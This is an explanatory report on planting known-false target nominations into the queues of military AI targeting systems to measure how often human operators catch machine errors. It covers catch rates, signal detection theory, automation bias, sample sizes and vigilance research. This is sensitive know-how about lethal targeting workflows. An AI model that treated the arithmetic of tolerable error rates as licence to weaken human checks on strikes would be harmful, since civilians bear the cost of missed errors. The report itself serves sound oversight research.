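# Planting false target nominations to measure how often operators catch machine errors in fielded weapon systems

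## What planting false target nominations would measure

Some military software searches sensor data and proposes particular objects, people or places as targets. Each proposal is called a target nomination. A person, called the confirming operator, then approves, rejects or defers it. Armed forces rely on the operator to stop the machine's mistakes, but nobody outside the armed forces can say how often this works. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

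To measure how often operators catch machine errors, testers could slip nominations they know to be false into an operator's normal queue and count how many the operator rejects. Airports already do something similar with X-ray images of baggage. For AI advice, the closest published proposal is the "reliance drill" in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024). An organisation puts deliberate mistakes into the advice its staff receive, and staff pass if they spot and reject them. Under the proposal, such drills could take place during real work in some settings. In its medical example, perhaps one in a thousand AI-drafted emails to patients would contain a planted error. Its military example confines the drill to a dedicated training environment because the risk in real operations is too high. No armed force appears to have published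 an account of planting nominations in a fielded targeting system, so most conclusions about the idea have to be inferred from other fields.

### From sensor data to a decision

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, proposes a workflow and shows the operator's place in it. The paper does not describe a system in service.

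Suppose a satellite photographs a stretch of farmland. A neural network trained on labelled pictures of military vehicles scores each type of target between 0 and 1, and it gives a fuel lorry a score of 0.9 for "rocket launcher". The software raises an alert and adds the detection to a queue, where an analyst looks at the image again. Other software may then match the target with a weapon and estimate the danger to friendly troops and civilians. At the last step, which Lowrance and colleagues reserve for humans, an officer assesses the case under the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and decides whether to attack.

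Either the analyst or the officer could reject the lorry, but the analyst may never see it. A wide scan might produce thousands of detections in seconds, far more than the analysts can re-inspect, so the design lets detections skip the analysts' queue when the network's score is high and the commander has accepted more risk. The officer is then the only person who checks them. A measurement therefore has to specify whose decisions it covers, because a nomination planted in the analyst's queue tests something different from one planted at the final step.

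Planting false nominations also requires a definition of "false." Lowrance and colleagues mention a network that mistakes a T-72 tank for a T-90, but that object is still an enemy tank. Nominating the fuel lorry is the kind of error that matters here, because the lorry is not a valid target.

### Catch rate, false rejection rate and what gets through

Three quantities describe the outcome. The machine's false nomination rate, *f*, is the share of its nominations that are false. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of false nominations that operators reject. The false rejection rate is the share of correct nominations that operators reject.

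A false nomination gets through when the machine makes the mistake and the operator fails to catch it. The first happens in a share *f* of all nominations, and the second in a share 1 − *c* of those. So the share of nominations that are both false and approved is

*f*(1 − *c*).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 nominations, 50 are false. Operators catch 80 percent of the false ones and approve 95 percent of the 950 correct ones.

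| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False nominations | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Correct nominations | 902.5 | 47.5 | 950 |
| All | 912.5 | 87.5 | 1,000 |

The formula gives 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent of all nominations. The share of approvals that are wrong is slightly higher, at 10 out of about 912, or 1.1 percent. If the catch rate fell to 40 percent and nothing else changed, operators would approve 30 false nominations, and 3.2 percent of approvals would be wrong.

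*f* and *c* may well be linked, so a better machine may not mean proportionally fewer wrongful approvals. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors of over-reliance when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers halve *f* from 5 to 2.5 percent, and operators who now see fewer mistakes relax until their catch rate drops from 80 to 60 percent. The share that gets through was 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent, and is now 0.025 × 0.40, which is still 1 percent. Someone who measured only the machine would see an improvement and miss that wrongful approvals had not fallen.

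An operator who defers a decision by asking for another pass of the sensor has neither caught the error nor let it through. The arithmetic above covers only final decisions, so a real programme would need a rule for nominations that stay open. If every deferral counted as a catch, an operator who deferred everything would appear to catch every error.

### Why ordinary records do not reveal the catch rate

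A targeting system could log every nomination and every operator decision and still leave *c* unknown, because the log would not record what was really there.

After a strike, often nobody visits the site to establish what the weapon hit. Aerial images may confirm that a building collapsed without showing who was inside. Rejected nominations get even less attention, since there is no damage to examine and usually no reason to go back. Lowrance and colleagues sensibly recommend adding false detections to the network's training data, but someone must first recognise them as false.

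The approval rate does not show how often operators catch machine errors. In the example, operators approve about 91 percent of nominations. An operator who ignored the images and rejected 8.75 percent of nominations at random would have the same approval rate, but 5 percent of the approved nominations would be false, the same proportion as before review. This operator would let through more than four times as many errors as an operator in the example.

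Agreement with the machine has the same weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that researchers use agreement to measure reliance. But an operator who agrees may have checked the evidence and found it sound, or may have deferred to the software. Telling these apart requires cases where the machine is known to be wrong, which planted false nominations provide.

However, an operator could catch every planted error and still be choosing from a bad list. Planting does not reveal targets that the machine never nominates. According to Lowrance and colleagues, analysts find those only by spot-checking raw sensor data without any cue from the software. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) also warns that machine-made lists can narrow the choice so far that reviewers never see other targets or the option of not striking.

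### How the airport method reverses

In the airport method, threat image projection (TIP), software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' bags while screeners are at work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that real threats are so rare that screeners get little practice and almost no feedback, and the insertions provide both. They also yield a hit rate, the proportion of inserted threats that a screener finds, which supervisors use to identify people who need more training. The hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would find real threats, because some of the inserted images look artificial or show a weapon where no attacker would put it.

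Applying this scheme to targeting reverses almost all of it. A screener has to notice the rare threat among bags expected to be harmless. An operator confirming a machine's nominations expects real targets, since nobody would keep using a machine that was usually wrong, and has to notice the rare nomination that isn't one. The planted item is therefore a non-target, and the correct response is to refuse to confirm it.

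Missing a test item is also more dangerous in targeting than in baggage screening. A screener who misses a fictional bomb lets through a bag with no bomb in it, but an operator who misses a planted nomination approves a strike, possibly on a real house. Before anyone could try this in live operations, the system would need an interlock, a technical block that stops a planted nomination from leading to weapon release whatever the operator decides.

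In research on visual search, the "target" is whatever the observer is supposed to find, such as a gun in a bag. The operator confirming nominations is supposed to find the false ones, so in that literature's terms a "hit" is rejecting a false nomination and a "false alarm" is rejecting a correct one.

### Prevalence and the criterion

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that the operator must catch, which is 5 percent in the example. It matters because people tend to miss rare things more often than common ones, even when both are equally visible. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags with a threat from 50 percent to 1 percent.

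Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements, separates two possible causes. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying "yes", which for a confirming operator means "yes, this nomination is false". Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the usual formulas. With the catch rate as hits and the false rejection rate as false alarms, they become

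*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

criterion = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 5 percent becomes −1.64). Textbooks often write the criterion as *c*, which is unfortunate in this context, since *c* is already the catch rate.

The operators in the example have a *d′* of about 2.49 and a criterion of 0.40, where a positive criterion means a lean towards approval. A criterion shift is a change in how readily a person says yes or no, without a change in the ability to tell the cases apart. If these operators become more reluctant to reject in this way, and their false rejection rate drops from 5 to 2 percent, then by the formulas their catch rate falls from 80 to about 67 percent. A commander might see an improvement, because operators now hold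 up fewer good targets, but the number of false nominations that get through rises from 10 to nearly 17 per thousand.

According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, research consistently finds that making targets rare mostly shifts the criterion and changes sensitivity very little. It is less clear whether this would happen to confirming operators, because the effect depends partly on feedback. Lyu and colleagues asked people to pick out abnormal blood cells and lowered the share of abnormal cells from 50 to 20 percent. Participants who learned after each answer whether they had been right became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Without that feedback, the effect was small or absent in both experts and novices. Confirming operators seldom learn whether they were right, which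 might protect them. But earlier studies that Lyu and colleagues review found the effect without any feedback when people already knew that the target was rare, and an operator who has heard that the machine is 95 percent accurate knows that its errors are rare.

Leaning towards approval isn't necessarily a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking AI-assisted work as a detection task and gives a rule for how strong the evidence should be before a checker calls an item an error. The best threshold is the odds that the item is correct, multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake in leaving correct items alone to what is at stake in catching errors. With 950 correct nominations and 50 false ones, the odds are 19 to 1. If both mistakes are equally bad, an operator should reject a nomination only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely to come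 from a false nomination as from a correct one. If approving a false nomination is 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the evidence need only be more likely to come from a false nomination than from a correct one.

A programme that scored only catches would reward operators for rejecting everything, so it also needs to measure the false rejection rate. That requires nominations that someone has independently confirmed as correct, which planted false nominations can't provide. Planting also raises the prevalence of false nominations. Adding 50 to the 1,000 would raise it from 5 to about 9.5 percent, and operators who noticed might start rejecting nominations more readily than before the test.

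### Automation bias and the habit of saying yes

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Planted nominations test only for errors of commission. Their military example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In some of them, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a human failed to catch a false nomination, confirming the engagement of a track that the system had wrongly identified.

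Operators can also fail to take in machine output that is correct. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. A catch rate would not have warned of this failure, because it measures only how often operators catch the machine's errors.

The experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin comes close to measuring 1 − *c* in a laboratory version of the task. It compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the modeled chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The paper also gives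 a figure of 3.9 percent for cadets, but its denominator includes trials with correct advice, which a catch rate has to exclude. An important difference from targeting is that participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a confirming operator starts from the machine's proposal.

The operator's routine answer is also a "yes" that starts an action, whereas the screener's routine answer lets the belt keep running. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, had people watch a rapid stream of digits. Those told to press a button for every digit except 3 pressed wrongly on 38 percent of the 3s. When others had to press only for a 3, wrong presses fell below 1 percent. Making people in the first group wait 450 milliseconds cut their errors to 26 percent. The wait changed their criterion but did not measurably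 change their sensitivity. Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016), in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, describe an earlier simulation with firearms that had a similar result. Participants mistakenly shot friends about equally often when 11 or 50 percent of the figures were foes, and much more often when 89 percent were.

These decisions took about a second. An operator with several minutes and another image to consult may behave quite differently, though one working through a long queue under pressure might behave similarly.

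## How many planted nominations are needed, and what they can estimate

Leaving deferrals aside, an operator either rejects or approves each planted nomination. The share rejected is an estimate of the catch rate, *c*, and the standard statistics of proportions show how far off that estimate could be. Those statistics assume that operators are equally likely to reject every plant and that one result doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is quite true of people at work, so the simplest calculations overstate the estimate's precision.

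### What 90 catches out of 100 establish

Suppose operators reject 90 of 100 plants. Their true catch rate may not be 90 percent, since operators who catch 85 percent in the long run will sometimes catch 90 of 100. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the range of catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. At the lower end of the 95 percent interval, operators would catch 90 or more plants only 2.5 percent of the time. At the upper end, they would catch 90 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Here the interval runs from 82.4 to 95.1 percent.

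The interval covers a wide range of misses, which are the dangerous outcomes. If the machine makes 50 false nominations per thousand, operators would let through two or three of them at the top of the interval and nine at the bottom. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, and 9 catches out of 10 are consistent with any catch rate from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. With 900 catches out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 88 and 92 percent. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many planted nominations.

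Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, which gives an interval of 84 to 96 percent here. It is least reliable when the true rate is near 0 or 100 percent, and a good catch rate is near 100. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true rate. With 100 trials, a 95 percent interval contains it 95.2 percent of the time when the true rate is 10.6 percent, but only 91.1 percent of the time when the true rate is 10.7 percent. With 592 trials and a true rate of 0.5 percent, the interval contains the true rate 79 percent of the time.

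For samples above 40, one recommended method is to add two successes and two failures to the count and then use the textbook formula. That turns 90 out of 100 into 92 out of 104 and gives an interval of 82.3 to 94.6 percent. The exact interval is slightly wider because it is conservative by design. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives a formula for the number of extra trials needed to offset this, which is small in this example.

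### When operators catch every plant

A unit that catches every plant may still have a miss rate above zero. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching *n* plants in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper 95 percent confidence limit of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, operators would have to catch about 300 plants without a miss.

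This test is hard to pass. Operators with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half what the standard allows, would catch all 300 plants only 22 percent of the time. After one miss, the programme would need about 470 plants in total to support the same claim. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets followed wrong advice on about 8 percent of the easier trials. Operators with that miss rate would have about a 1 percent chance of catching even 50 plants in a row. Unless confirming operators are far better than the cadets, a programme would see misses early and seldom need the rule.

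Multiplying two such limits gives a figure more pessimistic than its 95 percent label implies, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose investigators check 300 of the machine's nominations and find none false, and operators then catch all 300 plants. Each result supports a limit of 1 percent. Their product, one in 10,000, is higher than a true 95 percent limit on the share of nominations that are both false and approved. Comparing two systems by such products might even rank them in the wrong order.

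### Detecting a decline

A commander may care less about the exact catch rate than about whether it has dropped since a software update or a change of staff. A fall from 90 to 80 percent doubles the share of false nominations that get through.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a research unit in Cambridge, gives 201 trials per group for distinguishing a rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent at 80 percent power. A programme would therefore need about 200 plants both before and after a change to detect a fall in the operators' catch rate from 90 to 80 percent, and would still miss one such fall in five. For 90 percent power, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 90 power* gives 269 per group.

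The number of plants needed depends far more on the size of the fall in the catch rate than on the chosen statistical power. At 80 percent power, detecting a fall from 90 to 50 percent takes 21 plants per period, and detecting a fall from 90 to 70 percent takes 64. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent takes nearly 700 by the usual formula, even though operators would be missing 50 percent more errors. Planted nominations would quickly reveal that operators had stopped checking, but a slow decline could continue for a long time before anyone could distinguish it from chance.

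It takes fewer plants to compare operators with a fixed standard, because the standard has no sampling error of its own. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, works through a factory case with the same numbers. A manager wants to know if the share of defective products has risen from 10 to 20 percent. He accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of overlooking the rise, and the number of items he has to inspect is

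*N* = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 1.282 × √(0.20 × 0.80)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.

The square roots measure how much individual results vary at the old and new defect rates. The multipliers come from the two risks, and the 0.10 in the denominator is the change he wants to detect. A correction for counting in whole items raises the answer to 112. If a defect is a missed plant, about 110 plants would test whether a unit still meets a required catch rate of 90 percent. This is fewer than the Cambridge tables require, partly because the test looks only for a decline, while the tables allow for a change in either direction. The test also needs a standard, and nobody has published a catch rate for a fielded targeting system that could serve as one.

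### Plants reviewed by the same operator

Two hundred plants shown to 200 operators reveal more about a force than 200 plants shown to ten. Some operators are better than others, so results from the same person resemble one another, and each further plant for that person adds less news. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, a multiplier for the required sample. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives it as

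design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of plants per operator and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between operators. With 20 plants each and a *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The 201 plants per period become 392, or about 20 for each of 20 operators.

Nobody has published *ρ* for confirming operators. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values in practice between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the number of plants needed would rise to 965. Airport screening is a closer parallel. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* reports how consistently the method ranks screeners, and its figures imply a *ρ* of only about 0.01 to 0.025, which would raise the number of plants by less than half. However, those screeners had all trained and certified to a common standard, and operators might vary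 more in a force that mixed experienced analysts with new arrivals.

Operators will also see different numbers of plants, because some review more nominations than others. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* adjusts the design effect formula for this to 1 + [(CV² + 1)*m* − 1]*ρ*, where *m* is now the average number of plants per operator and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by *m*. If operators average 20 plants with a standard deviation of 10, the design effect rises from 1.95 to 2.2. The formula somewhat overstates the number of plants needed for most ways of analysing individual results.

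The formula also limits the equivalent number of independent trials to the number of operators divided by *ρ*, however many plants each operator reviews. Ten operators with a *ρ* of 0.05 can supply the equivalent of at most 200 independent trials, just short of the 201 needed. This limit applies when the operators stand in for a larger group or when different people serve in the two periods. If the same ten serve in both, their individual differences largely cancel and the formula corrects too much.

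Decisions can also cluster by plant. If a programme built only 20 false nominations and showed all of them to every operator, it would have thousands of decisions but only 20 examples of machine error, and a few errors that were unusually easy to catch could raise the overall catch rate.

### How long it would take

The time needed to reach a given sample size depends on the volume of work and the insertion rate. Assume that an operator reviews 40 real nominations a shift and works 20 shifts a month, or 800 nominations a month. The insertion rate is 2 percent, equal to the one fictional threat per 50 bags used in one of the airport studies in Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The last line of the table instead uses one plant per thousand, the rate in the medical example by Hunter and colleagues.

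| | One operator | Unit of 20 | Force of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real nominations a month | 800 | 16,000 | 400,000 |
| Plants a month at 2 percent | 16 | 320 | 8,000 |
| Time to collect 100 plants | 6 months | 7 shifts | under 1 shift |
| Time per period to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent | 12.5 months | 1.25 months | half a shift |
| The same at one plant per thousand | 21 years | 25 months | 10 shifts |

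Estimating a unit's catch rate takes about 400 planted nominations per period, because results cluster by operator. Estimating a single operator's rate takes about 200, because only that person's results matter. Estimating the rate for the whole force also takes about 200, because hardly any operator would see more than one plant.

These volumes are hypothetical, and the results depend heavily on them. An operator who reviewed five nominations a shift would see two plants a month and take more than eight years to reach 200. Airport screeners reach 200 much faster because they look at so many bags. In the study by Buser and colleagues, each screener saw an average of 345 fictional threats per half-year, at an insertion rate of 2.9 percent. Each therefore viewed almost 12,000 bags per half-year and would have reached 200 fictional threats in about three and a half months.

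At the rates in the table, comparing one year with the next for a single confirming operator would take more than two years. By then the software would probably have changed, and the operator might have moved to another post. A measurement of the whole force would have far more plants than it needs. Cutting the insertion rate to one in 2,000 would still yield 200 plants a month, and each operator would see one about every ten weeks. The results would then show how the force was doing but almost nothing about any individual.

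### When the plants are easier than the real errors

More plants make the estimate more precise, but they cannot help if the plants are unlike the machine's real errors.

Suppose operators catch 95 percent of easy errors, such as a tractor nominated as a tank in a clear image, and 50 percent of hard ones, such as a fuel lorry half hidden under trees. The programme's designers find easy errors simpler to make, so 80 percent of the plants are easy. The measured catch rate is

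0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 50 = 86 percent.

But the machine handles clear images well, and 70 percent of its real errors are hard. Against those, the same operators catch

0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 50 = 63.5 percent.

A commander who relied on the first figure would expect 14 of every 100 false nominations to get through, when 36 or 37 do. With 10,000 plants, the programme would report 86 percent, plus or minus 0.7 points, which is still more than 22 points too high. Buser and colleagues found a similar pattern at airports, where screeners detected a larger share of the inserted threats than of the real objects that testers tried to smuggle through.

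The remedy is to measure the catch rate separately for each type of error, then weight the results by how common each type is among real errors. In the example, catch rates of 95 and 50 percent give a weighted rate of 63.5 percent whatever the mix of plants, but the estimate is less precise. If a programme used 200 plants and only 40 were hard, the weighted rate would be uncertain by about 11 points either way, because it would depend mostly on the results from those 40. With 140 hard plants and 60 easy ones, the margin would shrink to 6 points. Designers should therefore use the most plants for types of error that are common among real errors and have uncertain catch rates.

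Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large library of test images that represents the objects screeners must find, at varying levels of difficulty. For one of their studies, police experts chose 64 bombs as a representative sample, and experienced screeners rated the difficulty of the bags that went with them. They also suggest that it might make sense to drop the easiest and hardest items. This helps when ranking people, since an item that everyone catches or everyone misses can't distinguish between them. But it would distort an estimate of how many errors get through, because the hardest items are the most likely to be missed.

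#### What if nobody knows the real mix?

Reweighting requires knowing the mix of easy and hard errors among real errors, and the available records distort it. The errors that come to light are mostly those operators caught, and operators catch more of the easy ones. In the example, 30 of 100 real errors are easy and 70 are hard. Operators catch 28.5 of the easy errors and 35 of the hard ones, so easy errors make up 45 percent of the catches but only 30 percent of the errors. Using the mix among the catches as weights would give a catch rate of 70 percent, still higher than the true rate of 63.5 percent.

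Dividing each count by the catch rate for its type corrects this, giving 28.5/0.95 = 30 and 35/0.50 = 70. The correction works only if someone follows up the rejected nominations and if the plants of each type are as hard to catch as the real errors they represent. It also fails for a type of error that operators never catch, because there are no catches to divide.

Without any record of the mix of easy and hard errors, planted nominations can only place the overall catch rate between 50 and 95 percent. If experts are confident that between 40 and 80 percent of real errors are hard, the range narrows to between 59 and 77 percent. Errors of a kind that nobody thought to plant widen the range again. If they made up a tenth of the total, and the other nine tenths had a catch rate of 63.5 percent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 57 to 67 percent. Reporting the rate for each type alongside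 such a range would be more honest than publishing a single figure.

### Estimating how many errors got through

Planted nominations can estimate how often operators catch machine errors. Combined with operators' rejections of real nominations, they can also estimate how many real errors the machine made and how many of those the operators missed.

Software engineers call the method error seeding. It goes back to a US air-defence network that showed radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure their performance. In the 1970s, programmers began putting known faults into programs and counting how many testers found. In a worked problem in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones. If they also found 73 percent of the real faults, the program had 219/0.73, or 300, real faults, and 81 are still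 unfound.

Suppose that operators reject 36 of the machine's own nominations that investigators later confirm were false, and that the planted nominations give an estimated catch rate of 0.9. Then the machine made about 36/0.9, or 40, false nominations, and operators approved about 4 of them. If the machine made 800 nominations in total, its false nomination rate, *f*, was about 5 percent. Investigators can estimate the number of false nominations approved without visiting the sites of approved strikes. They also don't have to check every rejection. If they checked a random quarter of the rejections and found nine false nominations, they could multiply by four to estimate the total of 36.

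This estimate is uncertain because the catch rate is uncertain. If the 0.9 came from 90 catches out of 100, the exact interval of 82.4 to 95.1 percent implies that between 2 and 8 errors passed, and random variation in the count of 36 widens that range further. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate proper confidence limits for such estimates.

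#### Are planted and real errors equally easy to catch?

The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to catch. If operators catch 90 percent of the plants but only 63.5 percent of the real errors, 36 rejections imply about 57 real errors, of which about 21 passed, rather than the 4 estimated from the plants.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* compared seeded errors with programs' own errors. The experiment put single errors into 17 independently written programs that all did the same job, which produced 408 faulty versions. Seeded errors could be made arbitrarily hard to find, but their difficulty varied widely, as did that of the programs' own errors. This suggests that artificial errors need not be obvious, but the variation means that one overall catch rate describes neither group well.

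*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared small artificial faults with 357 real ones from five open-source programs. Tests that detected more of the artificial faults also tended to detect more of the real ones, though the paper notes some inherent limits. A correlation of this kind would justify using plants to tell better operators from worse ones, but not dividing 36 by 0.9, which requires operators to catch plants and real errors at the same rate.

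*Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) suggests sorting faults that differ in difficulty into more uniform groups, which amounts to the separate estimates by type described above. It also compares seeding with recapture, in which testers mark each real fault they find and count how often they find it again. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations.

A targeting unit could adapt recapture without planting anything. Suppose one operator rejects 36 false nominations, and a second, who reviews the same queue without seeing those decisions, rejects 30. If 27 appear on both lists, the first operator caught 90 percent of the second operator's 30. Dividing 36 by 0.9 again gives an estimated total of 40. This method takes twice the labour, and investigators still have to confirm which rejections were right, but it uses real machine errors and keeps fictional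 targets out of a live system.

Its weakness is that two people tend to miss the same things. Suppose there are 40 real errors, 28 of them hard to catch, and two operators each catch 95 percent of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. Each operator catches about 25 errors, and about 18 of those are caught by both. The calculation then gives a total of 36 errors and a catch rate of 70 percent, but the true figures are 40 and 63.5 percent. The estimate would be even worse if the same instructor had taught both operators to overlook the same clue.

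Lloyd and colleagues find that planting a few faults in a program greatly improves the estimate of how many real ones remain when testers have found few of them, but stops being worth the effort once testers have found about two thirds. Software testers keep searching the same program, so they can also estimate how many faults remain from how quickly new discoveries slow down. An operator usually reviews a nomination only once, so even when the catch rate is high, there is no similar evidence of missed errors without plants or a second reviewer.

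### Correct nominations that operators reject

The log of real nominations looks as if it might supply the false rejection rate, which false plants cannot, but it mixes two things. If *a* is the false rejection rate, the share of real nominations that operators reject is

*f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *a*.

The log gives the overall rejection rate and the plants give *c*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *f* and the false rejection rate. The operators in the earlier example reject 8.75 percent of nominations and catch 80 percent of the false ones. Their false rejection rate must be 7.3 percent if *f* is 2 percent, but 2.6 percent if *f* is 8 percent. The same records could therefore come from cautious operators working with a good machine or more trusting operators working with a poor one.

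Airports have run into this problem when inserting fictional threats into images of real passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that an alarm on a bag without a fictional threat is not necessarily false, since the screener may have found a real weapon. Some systems for checked baggage insert images of whole bags instead, and in their study half of these were harmless. Any alarm on a harmless inserted bag is false, so the share of these bags that set off alarms gives the false alarm rate directly.

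The equivalent for targeting would be a nomination known to be correct, such as an old image of a rocket launcher that troops later captured. If operators rejected 5 of 100 such items, their measured false rejection rate would be 5 percent, with an exact confidence interval of 1.6 to 11.3 percent. With 20 rejections out of 400, the interval would be about 3 to 8 percent. Combining the 5 rejections out of 100 with 90 catches out of 100 false plants would put the operators' sensitivity, *d′*, at about 2.9, plus or minus half a unit. Approving a known-correct item would be the right answer, but the vehicle would no longer be there, so the interlock would have to cover these items as well.

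### How planting changes the proportion of errors

If the insertion rate is *i*, planting raises the prevalence of false nominations from *f* to

(*f* + *i*) / (1 + *i*).

Two plants per 100 real nominations have very different effects depending on how often the machine errs.

| Machine's false nomination rate | Prevalence with 2 plants per 100 | Share of all false nominations that are planted |
|---|---|---|
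| 10 percent | 11.8 percent | 17 percent |
| 5 percent | 6.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 80 percent |

Planted nominations barely change the operator's work if the machine errs often, but if it seldom errs, they make false nominations about five times as common, so four out of five that the operator sees are tests. People tend to catch more of what they see more often, so when the machine seldom errs, the measured catch rate would probably be higher than the rate without plants.

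Planting known-correct nominations along with the false ones could keep the overall proportion of false nominations unchanged. Suppose 2 false nominations are planted for every 100 the machine produces. If 10 percent of the machine's nominations are false, this takes 18 known-correct plants, and the 20 plants together add a fifth to the operator's workload. If 0.5 percent are false, it takes 398, and operators would spend most of their time on tests.

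The other option is to plant less often. If the machine errs in 0.5 percent of cases, a programme could insert only about one plant per 400 real nominations without raising the prevalence of false nominations by more than half. The unit of 20 would then need ten months per period, instead of five weeks, to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 percent. A single operator would need more than eight years.

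## Laboratory experiments with artificial signals and wrong advice

Planting false nominations would probably change how operators work as well as measure it. The researchers who first added artificial signals to monitoring tasks hoped to keep military watch-keepers alert, and they tested whether people detected more real signals when fake ones were mixed in.

### Keeping watch-keepers alert

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that the radar observers missed more and more blips as a flight went on, although they were well trained and highly motivated. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simulated radar display and reproduced the problem. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half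 hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

Many later studies found that sensitivity, *d′*, stays about the same during a watch while the criterion rises, meaning that people require more evidence before they report a signal. One explanation is that they gradually learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of items.

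If people miss signals partly because they expect so few, adding artificial ones might help. Garvey, Taylor and Newlin studied artificial signals in 1959, and others soon followed. The US Navy was interested in the wider problem of operator vigilance. Mackie's *Human Factor Problems in Anti-Submarine Warfare* (1967) lists vigilance among the subjects of 36 reports written between 1958 and 1967 under a research contract on sonar technicians.

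Wilkinson's 1964 experiment resembles planted nominations because some of its artificial signals were identical to the real ones. As Reece (1973) describes in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, participants listened to tones for an hour at a time and had to tell half-second tones from slightly shorter ones. Adding 40 artificial signals improved their detection of the real signals, and telling them how they had done improved it further. Participants also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they had become more willing to report a signal.

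Other attempts to improve detection with artificial signals failed. In *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, Bergum and Lehr (1963) had National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas, watch a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another. The trainees pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light, which happened 12 times an hour. Three groups of 20 also had to respond to false signals, either a separate light or a loud tone. Over 135 minutes, all three groups detected fewer and fewer real signals, as did a control group that received no false ones. The groups with false signals did slightly worse overall than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

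The false signals were easy to tell apart from the real ones, and the trainees' responses to them declined very little. An experimenter who scored only the false signals would have concluded that the trainees were still alert, even though they were missing more of the real signals. Planted nominations that operators can easily recognise could mislead a commander in the same way.

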